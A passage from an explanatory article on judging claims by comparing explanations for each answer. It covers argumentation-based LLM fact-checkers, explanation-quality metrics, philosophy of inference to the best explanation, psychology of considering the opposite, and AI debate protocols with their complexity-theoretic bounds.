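$$v = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a, \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Stronger support thus moves the score part of the way towards 1, and a stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

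Suppose a claim starts with a base score of 0.5, its supporting argument scores 0.8 and its attacking argument scores 0.6. Support is ahead by 0.2 and the distance from 0.5 to 1 is 0.5, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the verdict is "true". If the two arguments' scores were swapped, the claim would end at 0.4. If the model had given the claim a base score of 0.3, the original arguments would bring it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the verdict would be "false" even though the supporting argument is stronger.

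The claim's own starting score can therefore matter more than the arguments. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. These scores would raise the claim to 0.575 if it started at a neutral 0.5. Their example shows a final score of 0.75, which fits a starting score of about 0.71.

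With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the formula reduces to 0.5 plus half the difference between the two scores, so the verdict depends only on which argument scored higher. This version is an unusually clean test of comparison because the model uses no search results, training or prior estimate of whether the claim is true.

Freedman and colleagues tested the ArgLLM on claims about common misconceptions, claims that take several steps of reasoning, and claims from medical examinations. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. They ran seven language models on all three sets and GPT-4o on only the medical claims, for 22 tests in total. In 21 of them, the neutral version was less accurate than asking the same model directly whether the claim was true. The average loss was about six points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% with the direct question to 74%. The only gain was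 one point, for Gemma 7B on the reasoning claims. The ArgLLM used more computation than the direct question, so the direct question's higher accuracy didn't come from extra computation.

When the claim started from the model's own confidence, accuracy rose by about six points on average and roughly equalled that of the direct question. But this version should be compared with the model's confidence in the claim without any arguments, which Freedman and colleagues also report. Against that baseline, the arguments improved accuracy in 10 tests, left it unchanged in 6 and reduced it in 6. The average gain was 0.3 points, while chance alone can easily move accuracy on 500 claims by two points. A few results were better, such as Mixtral's rise from 77% to 81% on the misconceptions.

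A second layer, in which every argument gets its own supporter and attacker, made little difference. In these tests, the model scored each argument in a separate prompt and never read the two side by side, so the results are weaker evidence against comparing texts than against comparing scores.

Besides accuracy, ArgLLMs are meant to let a user who disagrees with the verdict find the argument responsible and correct its score. In one case Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, because the argument contained a fallacy, changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on one side can never move the claim towards the other side. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website where users can adjust scores with sliders, add their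 own arguments and upload documents for the model to draw on. The paper demonstrates the tool but doesn't measure its accuracy.

### Several models, one graph

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends ArgLLMs to use several models. Three small language models each write up to three arguments about a claim. A program joins the arguments into one graph, and GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scores them for relevance, factual accuracy and clarity. DF-QuAD again produces the verdict.

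An ArgLLM requires an argument on each side, but MArgE doesn't. It leaves the number of arguments and the side each one takes to its small models, so if all three wrongly treat a false claim as true, the graph may contain nine supporting arguments and no attacking ones. The rule for combining strengths also favors the side with more arguments. Three supporting arguments with a strength of 0.5 each combine to 0.875 and outweigh a single attacking argument of 0.8. If the three make the same point in different words, this repeats the mistake of counting sources. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, but this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

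They used the same three kinds of claims as Freedman and colleagues. These are the results with one layer of arguments:

| Accuracy (%) | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

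With a neutral start, MArgE beat the vote on two of three sets, but it used GPT-4o mini to score the arguments, and the vote did not use that model. GPT-4o mini on its own was 9 to 18 points more accurate than the graph whose arguments it had scored. Having it rate the claim as well added about 13 points on average, more than any other design choice. Most of MArgE's lead over the small models therefore comes from a stronger model's rating of the claim.

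The last row should be compared with GPT-4o mini alone. The arguments raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on misconceptions, barely raised it on reasoning, and lowered it by 4.5 points on medicine, a subject the small models knew little about. A second layer of arguments reduced the loss on medicine to 2.7 points. Even with arguments from only two small models, GPT-4o mini had to read between 3,600 and 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per claim for one layer, and more than 11,000 for two.

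Ng and colleagues isolate the benefit of a shared graph by comparing MArgE with a vote among three separate graphs, built and scored in the same way. With one layer of arguments, the shared graph was one to three points more accurate. They also had GPT-4o mini judge debates between pairs of the small models. Its accuracy ranged from 49% to 84%. On the misconceptions, it was high when Llama defended the correct answer against Phi and low when they swapped sides.

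### Measuring what makes an explanation good

An ArgLLM uses a language model's own numerical rating of how good an argument is. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) instead defined the qualities of a good explanation in advance and measured each one separately. They tested their method, IBE-Eval, on questions about cause and effect rather than on claims to fact-check. One question is whether a balloon expanded because "I blew into it" or "I pricked it".

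A language model writes an explanation for each option as a series of if–then steps, together with the assumption behind each step. If someone blows into a balloon, it inflates; if it inflates, it expands. IBE-Eval then measures four qualities:

- *Consistency* is whether the conclusion follows logically. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into a logic program, and a solver tries to prove the outcome from the cause.
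- *Parsimony* is simplicity, which the researchers measure in two ways. *Proof depth* is the number of rules the solver needs, two in the balloon example. *Concept drift* is the number of nouns in the explanation that don't occur in the question or the answer.
- *Coherence* is how strongly each "if" implies its "then", according to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. IBE-Eval averages the score over all the steps.
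- *Uncertainty* is the amount of hedging, such as "might" or "probably".

A linear formula combines the measurements into one score for each explanation, and the method picks the explanation with the higher score. Dalal and colleagues fitted the formula to questions with known answers. They tested it on explanations that three language models wrote for two sets of questions, which gives six results for each criterion. Guessing would be right half the time.

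| Criterion | Correct answers, range over six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 51–55 |
| Proof depth | 53–67 |
| Concept drift | 57–67 |
| Coherence | 56–66 |
| Uncertainty | 56–70 |
| All combined | 70–77 |

Consistency was almost useless, because the models wrote logically valid explanations for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. They added premises to make wrong answers follow, which made those explanations less parsimonious, with on average 6% more proof steps and 10% more new concepts than explanations for right answers. Hedging was the best single predictor overall. The models used more cautious language when they defended the weaker option.

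That last finding needs some care because hedging reflects the writer's confidence, and only indirectly whether the explanation is right. A model with high confidence in a false answer won't hedge, and IBE-Eval has no access to facts that could correct the error. Dalal and colleagues found explanations that were consistent but factually wrong.

As baselines, GPT-3.5 and people each picked the more plausible of the two explanations. GPT-3.5 was right 54% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the combined formula. People were right 90% to 100% of the time on a sample. These people had also written the paper, though they saw only the explanations. But each explanation reveals the cause and the effect it connects, so ordinary knowledge about balloons would have been enough. Their success suggests that the explanations contained what a judge needed and that GPT-3.5 made poor use of it.

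The 19-point gap between the formula and GPT-3.5 is partly an effect of training, because the formula had learned from labelled examples and GPT-3.5 had not. The results also lack the baseline that Freedman and colleagues used, a model that answers the question directly, so it is unclear whether comparing explanations was any better than asking a model directly.

### Why training matters so much

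A second explanation helped the judges that were given labelled claims: Kumar and colleagues' classifiers and G-Defense, the 2026 program by Wang and colleagues. Language models without labelled examples usually lost accuracy when they had to decide from a pair of explanations. RAFTS, which used ten solved examples, is the main case of an untrained model that did well.

The cues in IBE-Eval suggest one reason for this. Hedging and added premises distinguish weak explanations from strong ones to some degree. A model that reads for content may give these cues little weight, whereas a classifier can learn how useful they are from a thousand labelled claims. The cues would depend on the writer as much as on the claim. That would fit the failure of Gemma's justifications, and it would mean that a judge trained on one model's explanations might not work well on another's.

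The other likely reason is that an untrained judge loses the use of its own opinion of the claim when it decides from two texts alone. Adding that opinion back raised accuracy by about six points in ArgLLMs, and by about thirteen in MArgE, where the opinion came from a stronger model. Two short arguments have to be very informative to make up for such a loss, and those in Freedman and colleagues' tests weren't.

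RAFTS, CRAVE and MArgE outperform rival systems, but this is weak evidence that the second explanation helps, because the systems differ in too many other ways. The cleanest test, by Freedman and colleagues, is negative. Kumar and colleagues' test is negative for untrained judges and positive for trained ones, if the label in the template did no harm. A more decisive experiment would compare a single explanation, repeated votes and a competing pair of explanations, using the same model, evidence and amount of computation for each. It would also need a current model, since the strongest one Freedman and colleagues tried was GPT-4o, from 2024.

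## Why would the true answer have the better explanation?

Choosing the better of two explanations leads to the truth only if the true answer usually has the better one. Untrained judges mostly did badly at this comparison, but there are reasons to expect the method to work. Philosophers of science have defended a similar rule of inference, a simple calculation shows how comparison removes some errors, and psychologists have found that people judge more even-handedly after considering the opposite view.

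### Inference to the best explanation

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus did not follow the orbit predicted by Newton's theory of gravitation. An error in the theory was a poor explanation, given its long record of success. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet instead, and astronomers soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abduction* (2011) uses this case to illustrate *inference to the best explanation*. In the textbook version of this rule, a reasoner gathers the candidate explanations of some evidence and accepts the best one as true.

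The rule would be nearly empty if "best" meant "most probable", because it would then only mean believing whatever is likeliest. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, therefore separates the *likeliest* explanation from the *loveliest*, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. In Lipton's account, scientists treat loveliness as a sign of likeliness, favouring explanations that cover many facts, make precise statements, describe a mechanism or simplify the overall picture. He admits that it is unclear why the loveliest explanation should also be the likeliest.

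*Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) argues that the answer depends on the subject. It cites Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who found simplicity a useful guide in physics but a dangerous one in biology. A judge's idea of a good explanation may likewise be reliable for one kind of claim and misleading for another.

Fact-checking programs follow the rule only loosely. A scientific hypothesis has to account for the evidence, whereas a text written to defend a label is more like a lawyer's argument, which can cite the helpful evidence and leave out the rest. For example, an argument for the false rumour about salt on Weibo can cite the three reports that lean towards it. But those reports are also easy to explain if the rumour is false, since people repeat rumours whether or not they are true. The one report with detailed evidence against the rumour is much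 harder to explain if the rumour is true. In L-Defense, neither explanation has to account for the other side's evidence.

Lipton's work also suggests that a judge should look for what differs between the two explanations. People often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer names something that made the difference. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician studying childbed fever, noticed that almost all the cases in his hospital occurred in one of its two maternity wards, so he could set aside every cause the wards shared. Medical students who came straight from autopsies examined women only in the ward with the fever, and the infections stopped after he had the students disinfect their hands. Similarly, a judge can set aside details that appear in both explanations, such as Voyager 2's flyby in the two texts about Neptune, because they don't favour either answer.

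### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's influential objection to the rule is that people can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, identifies the rule's unstated premise that no explanation missing from the list is as good as the best one on it. The paper argues that anyone who relies on the rule needs a reason to think the truth is on the list, not that the truth is usually missing.

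Dellsén gives the example of heredity. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a theory of it in the nineteenth century, and all three were false. Biologists formulated the chromosome theory only in the early twentieth century. Until then, even someone who compared the available theories perfectly would have chosen a false one.

This objection also applies to true-or-false questions, in a different form. If the claim is precise enough, one of the two labels must be right, so the right answer is always on the list. But the judge compares two texts, and the text for the right label may be poor. The missing premise is then that nobody could write a case for the losing label that would beat the winning text. That premise failed for the claim about old iPhones, because both of L-Defense's explanations left out the worn batteries.

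The label "false" is often harder to explain well than the label "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal to escape the bad-lot objection by adding the hypothesis that none of the others on the list is true. The list then must include a true hypothesis, but the added one is so vague that it predicts nothing definite, and it would rank low as an explanation. "False" is often vague in the same way, because a claim can be false in many ways and the writer needs to find the right one to make a strong case. The explanation refuting the claim about Joe Torre's wins was useful because it gave his real rank, fifth. Without that fact, the writer could only have objected that nothing in the evidence put him third, which sounds weak even though the conclusion is correct. This may partly explain why ChatGPT's ratings of L-Defense's explanations favoured the correct side less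 clearly when claims were false.

One proposed repair, from Alan Musgrave and Lipton, is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough in its own right. A fact-checker could apply this by answering "not enough information" when both explanations are poor. Dellsén replies that scientists presumably thought many theories they later discarded were good enough at the time. Theo Kuipers instead concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This is safer, but a judge who concludes only that one explanation is better than the other has not yet decided whether the claim is true.

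Lipton also argued that people who rank explanations reliably must have mostly true background beliefs, and so should also be good at thinking of explanations. Dellsén answers that a ranking can be sound relative to background beliefs that are wrong. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because the geophysics they accepted implied that continents could not move that fast. A language model that both writes and judges the explanations can fail in the same way, because one outdated fact can cause errors in both tasks. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the rule. But even a well-formulated version can't supply a fact that the writer of an explanation lacks.

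### Errors that cancel out

Even when both explanations are competent, the judge can go wrong because her standards vary from claim to claim. She may find everything plausible on a familiar subject and doubt everything on an unfamiliar one. Comparing the two explanations removes this kind of error, as a small model with invented numbers can illustrate.

The strength of an explanation, as the judge perceives it, averages $d/2$ for the true answer and $-d/2$ for the wrong one, so the true side is stronger by $d$ on average. Each explanation's strength varies randomly around its average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The judge also has a leniency $\ell$ on each claim, which raises or lowers the apparent strength of everything she reads about it. Leniency has mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Both kinds of variation are normally distributed.

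First, let the judge read a single explanation for a randomly assigned side, as in some forms of consultancy. She accepts its answer if its apparent strength is above zero, and otherwise chooses the opposite answer. Random variation and leniency both interfere, and her accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. If $d$, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are all 1, she is right about 64% of the time.

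Next, let her read both explanations and choose the stronger. With $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the random variation in the two texts, the difference between them is

$$\left(\tfrac{d}{2}+\varepsilon_1+\ell\right)-\left(-\tfrac{d}{2}+\varepsilon_2+\ell\right)=d+\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2.$$

The leniency has dropped out, because it raised or lowered both texts by the same amount. Her accuracy is now

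$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

or about 76%. The table shows how the two procedures compare under other assumptions, with $\sigma$ always at 1.

| Assumption | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| True side stronger by 1, leniency varies by 1 | 64% | 76% |
| True side stronger by 1, leniency never varies | 69% | 76% |
| True side stronger by 1, leniency varies by 3 | 56% | 76% |
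| Neither side stronger, leniency varies by 1 | 50% | 50% |
| True side *weaker* by 0.5, leniency varies by 1 | 43% | 36% |

A judge whose leniency never varied would get 69% from one explanation. About five points of the 12-point gain in the first row therefore come from removing the variation in leniency, and the other seven come from the information in the second explanation.

The quantity $d$ is the *truth advantage*, the degree to which arguments for the correct answer persuade the judge more than arguments for the wrong one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) state in *Confirmation bias* that debate can succeed only if truthful arguments have this advantage, and the same holds for comparing explanations. Comparison magnifies the advantage, whether it is positive or negative. If $d$ falls to −0.5, so that the wrong side is usually more persuasive, comparison lowers accuracy to 36%,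 which is worse than reading one side or tossing a coin.

A gain in average accuracy can therefore hide a loss on some claims. Suppose $d$ is 1 for 80% of claims and −0.5 for the other 20%, which are misleading. Average accuracy still rises from 60% with one side to 68% with both, but accuracy on the misleading claims falls from 43% to 36%.

The truth advantage depends on the judge as well as the texts. In the experiment by Dalal and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.14 in this model. For their fitted formula, which scored the same texts, $d$ is about 0.87.

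Comparison also doesn't remove a bias towards one label. Suppose the judge adds one point to the score of every explanation for "true". With $d$ at 1, she gets 92% of true claims right but only 50% of false ones. If half the claims are true, her accuracy falls from 76% to 71%. The bias affects the comparison because it raises only one of the two scores, while leniency raises both equally and cancels out.

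Finally, the 64% is easy to beat, because a randomly assigned side is wrong half the time. An ordinary fact-checking program chooses its own side and is usually right more than half the time. If it is right 80% of the time, a judge who trusts it will beat one who compares explanations at 76%. The model also leaves out anything the judge may already know about the subject. When GPT-4o checked medical claims for Freedman and colleagues, its accuracy from comparing scores corresponded to a sizable $d$ of about 0.9, but it still did better when asked directly.

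### Considering the opposite

People's preferences for one side are often systematic, because they tend to favour information that supports what they already believe. Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) attributes several errors of social judgement to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current belief. It reports two parallel experiments that tested a remedy, one on how people assess new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

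The researchers led participants to consider the opposite either by telling them to do so or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They compared this with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the fairness instruction did. A likely reason is that people who already think they are being fair do not know what to change, whereas considering the opposite is a specific task.

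Later experiments are closer to the situation of someone who reads a single explanation. Many studies have found that people who explain how an outcome might happen then consider it more likely, even though they know it is hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether a second explanation would undo this effect. During the 1993 baseball season, they gave 115 people who followed the sport detailed information about the seven teams in one division. Most participants then explained in writing how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of these also explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win.

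| Explanations written | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of the participant's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised participants' estimate of the team's chances by 23 points. A second explanation removed most or all of that increase, except when it was about the Marlins, an implausible alternative because participants expected the new team to finish last. Among those who explained only an Expos win, people who knew less about baseball rated the team's chances higher. This suggests that a lone explanation has the most influence on readers who are least able to check it.

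However, the second explanation only brought people's belief back to about where it would have been with no explanation. The experiment suggests that two explanations are safer than one, but it provides no evidence that two are better than none, because it measured belief and not accuracy.

In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining a convincing win by one football team and then a narrow win by the same team also removed the bias, so the second explanation did not have to support a different winner. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is hard to predict and then imagine further possibilities. This makes people less sure of one outcome, but someone judging a claim also needs to find out which answer is right.

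A second explanation can also make the bias worse. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the test with students who knew basketball. The students first explained why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Those who then explained why the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, might win became less confident in Portland. Those who instead explained why the Los Angeles Clippers, a very weak team, might win gave Portland a better chance than students who had explained only a Portland win.

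The researchers think people treat difficulty in explaining an outcome as evidence against it. If it is hard to explain how the Clippers could win, Portland's victory seems more certain. They describe a similar result by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, who asked people to list ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. People asked for two ways found the task easy and became less likely to see the real outcome as inevitable, while those asked for ten found it hard and became more likely to see it that way.

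The effect also varied between people and between questions. In the basketball experiment, the Lakers explanation worked mainly for students who were comfortable with ambiguity, and much less for those who preferred order and predictability. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), participants rated a supplier after seeing a high initial figure. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but did not clearly change their rating for service.

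In most of these studies, people wrote the explanations themselves. Someone using a fact-checker reads explanations written by others, which takes less effort and may have less effect. Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to this with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. All of them could question a language model they knew was usually right, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading those arguments did not make people more accurate overall, but it made them less inclined to adopt the model's own answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong. This fits the idea that a second explanation weakens undue trust in the first, but weakening trust improves accuracy only where the trust is misplaced.

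### Two conditions

All three arguments require a competent explanation for the true answer. Without one, the judge must choose from a bad lot, the truth advantage can turn negative, and readers may become more confident in the wrong answer, as the students became more confident in Portland after trying to make a case for the Clippers. A weak explanation is harmless when it defends a false answer, but the reader can't always tell whether it is weak because the answer is wrong or because the writer missed the decisive fact.

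The judge must also detect the difference between the two texts, which gets harder as models get better at defending wrong answers. Baseball followers needed a plausible second explanation before they would reconsider the first, so some skill in arguing for the wrong answer is useful when the reader starts with a bias. But a better case for the wrong answer also reduces the truth advantage unless the case for the right answer improves too. If $d$ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the model, the accuracy of comparing both sides falls from 76% to 64%, which is no better than reading one side when $d$ was 1.

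## How does this differ from a debate between two AI systems?

A judge who compares two independent explanations has to find the flaws in each one herself. In a debate, each side has a reason to find the other side's flaws and point them out. Irving and colleagues relied on this incentive in their 2018 proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly.

### The 2018 proposal

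In its simplest form, debate is a game between two AI systems:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system won.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

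Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before the last statement could have missed something important. The debate ends when one side gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

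The two systems follow one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. A system that changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses. If both argue well, the line they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

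The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that *self-play*, in which a model trains against a copy of itself, will lead both sides to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. Fact-checking systems such as L-Defense instead compare explanations for every new claim, and one of the two explanations has to support the wrong label, whereas both systems in a debate are free to defend the truth.

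Language models were too weak in 2018 for a test in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs each claimed an image showed a certain digit, then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time.

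For that result, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could change its digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. Comparing explanations keeps this safeguard, because each explanation is written for a fixed label. But the experiment didn't measure how much it helps to reply to the other player, because an honest player chose half of the pixels, and well-chosen pixels might have worked better than random ones even if neither player had seen the other's moves.

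### From one consultant to a critic

Between a single adviser and a full debate there are several intermediate protocols, and the table lists them in order.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, scored separately | The other side's case |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | Direct comparison |
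| One-turn simultaneous debate | Both cases together | Writers who expect an opponent |
| Debate with rebuttals | Both cases and the replies | Answers to the other side |
| Proposer–critic debate | One case and a critic's response | A second side that may agree |

In single consultancy, experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, though in the open form the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A judge who tends to believe whatever she reads will do badly with assigned answers. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, before they trained it as a judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

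Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge's leniency. Suppose a judge reads the case for "true" and is 80% confident that the claim is true, then separately reads the case for "false" and is 70% confident that it is false. The second judgment implies 30% confidence that the claim is true, so her average confidence that it is true is 55%. Averaging cancels out her leniency, as a direct comparison does. ArgLLMs that start from a neutral score work in much the same way.

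L-Defense and RAFTS are forms of double consultancy. A one-turn simultaneous debate gives the judge the same material, two opening cases whose writers have not seen each other's work. Arnesen and colleagues' debates begin this way, and the sides reply to each other only in the second turn.

The remaining difference is in training. Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants to persuade a judge who heard nobody else, and their debaters to win against an opponent. In most fact-checkers, the writer isn't trained to win at all. Apart from training, double consultancy and one-turn simultaneous debate are the same procedure, so experiments on either are direct evidence about comparing explanations. Experiments on debates with rebuttals are less direct evidence, because the rebuttals may account for the result. If the sides speak in turn, even a debate with one speech each includes a rebuttal,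 since the second speaker has read the first speech.

In proposer–critic debate, one system defends an answer and the other looks for flaws but may accept it. Experimenters usually run the other two-sided protocols in the table so that one side must argue for a wrong answer. A critic's agreement can be informative, provided the critic would have gained by finding a flaw.

### What a reply can do

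Arnesen and colleagues include a debate about a short story in which a family travels between planets. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new worlds, and quotes a character who plans a community with many children. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each argues that the other has misread the passage it quoted. The judge can't see the story, but each debater has given her an objection she might not have thought of herself.

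The rules for judging differ too. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing one misleading point, even if the opponent's other points stand. The false explanation about Neptune made two arguments, and under this rule refuting either would have won the debate. A judge who compares explanations weighs each text as a whole, so a strong paragraph may make up for a bad one.

Debaters can also narrow a large disagreement over many turns to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169, and Bob disputes it before a judge who can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes below 1,000.

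Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She correctly says 95 below 500, so to reach her total of 169 she must say there are 74 above it, when there are 73. Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to divide her 74 between 500–750 and 750–1,000, and again at least one count must be wrong. After about ten rounds they disagree about only one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

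If each side had given one explanation, the judge would have read one for the answer 169 and one for 168. Both could have described a plausible way of counting, so she would have had to count the primes herself to choose between them.

### One statement from each side

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve, can describe more exactly what replies add. A *complexity class* is a set of problems that a given kind of procedure can solve. In the theory of debate, the judge is usually a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists use this as a rough definition of what is practical to compute.

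Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P alone. If one system may give her a proof to check, the class is NP. If two opposing systems each give her one text without seeing the other's, the class is S2P ("symmetric polynomial time"). *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (Russell and Sundaram, 1995) describes this class using a machine that takes advice from two provers.

Let $L$ be the set of questions whose answer is "yes". Then $L$ is in S2P if there is a polynomial-time judge $R$ such that, for every question $x$,

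$$x \in L \;\Rightarrow\; \exists y\,\forall z\; R(x,y,z)=1,$$
$$x \notin L \;\Rightarrow\; \exists z\,\forall y\; R(x,y,z)=0.$$

Here $y$ is the text arguing for "yes", $z$ is the text arguing for "no", and $R = 1$ means that the judge rules "yes". Both texts must have length polynomial in the length of $x$. In words, the correct side always has a text that wins no matter what the other side writes. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) calls such a text irrefutable.

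Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, treat this as a zero-sum game with one simultaneous move. This small grid shows the judge's verdicts for a true claim, with three possible texts on each side:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "yes" side wins by writing $y_2$, because its column contains only 1s. For a false claim, the grid would have a row of only 0s. No grid can have both, because that column and row would cross in a cell that had to be both 1 and 0. Most of the texts in a grid can be poor. Here, $y_1$ and $y_3$ each lose to two of the three opposing texts. But the correct side's best text has to beat every opposing text, which is far more than a truth advantage requires.

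The claim that some spacecraft besides Voyager 2 has visited Neptune shows what is missing without replies. If the supporter speaks first and names a spacecraft, the opponent only has to show that this one never went there. If both write at the same time, the opponent has to rule out every spacecraft in advance. With a reply, the condition for a false claim becomes

$$x \notin L \;\Rightarrow\; \forall y\,\exists z\; R(x,y,z)=0,$$

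so the opponent may choose a different $z$ for each $y$. In S2P, a single $z$ has to defeat them all.

The class for debates in which the "yes" side speaks first and the "no" side replies is Σ2P, and with the order reversed it is Π2P. S2P lies inside both. Its best known bounds are

$$\mathrm{P^{NP}} \subseteq \mathrm{P^{prMA}} \subseteq \mathrm{S_2P} \subseteq \mathrm{ZPP^{NP}} \subseteq \Sigma_2\mathrm{P} \cap \Pi_2\mathrm{P}.$$

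Russell and Sundaram proved that S2P contains P^NP, the class of questions that a polynomial-time program can answer if it may repeatedly consult a solver for NP problems. They also proved that S2P contains MA, a version of NP in which the judge may toss coins while checking a proof and has a small chance of error. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (2025) improved on both results by showing that S2P contains P^prMA, where the program may consult a solver for MA problems whose inputs come with a guarantee, or promise. For the upper bound, Jin-Yi Cai proved in a 2007 paper that S2P is contained in ZPP^NP, the class of questions that a randomised program can answer with an NP solver if it may occasionally fail to answer but never answers wrongly.

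These bounds concern deciding which side is right, but writing the winning text may be harder. *Search versus Decision for $\mathsf{S}_2^\mathsf{P}$* (Fortnow, 2025) shows that finding this text is equivalent to TFNP^NP, a broad class of search problems. If the ability to decide such questions always let an efficient program find the text, then Σ2P ∩ Π2P would be contained in ZPP^NP, which nobody has proved. The analogy with fact-checking is loose, but it suggests that a model could reach the right verdict and still be unable to write the explanation that would establish it.

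### Many turns

Every further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question $q$, the "yes" side has a winning strategy if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1,$$

where $H$ is the judge and the $x_i$ are the statements. Irving and colleagues used a standard theorem to show that such debates can settle every question in PSPACE. This class contains everything that a program can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes by the method above belongs to it, and so does finding the best move in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

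S2P lies inside PSPACE. If the two were equal, the classes for debates with three or more turns (Σ3P, Σ4P and so on) would all collapse into Σ2P, which most theorists consider very unlikely. So in this idealised setting, replies greatly expand the range of problems a judge can decide.

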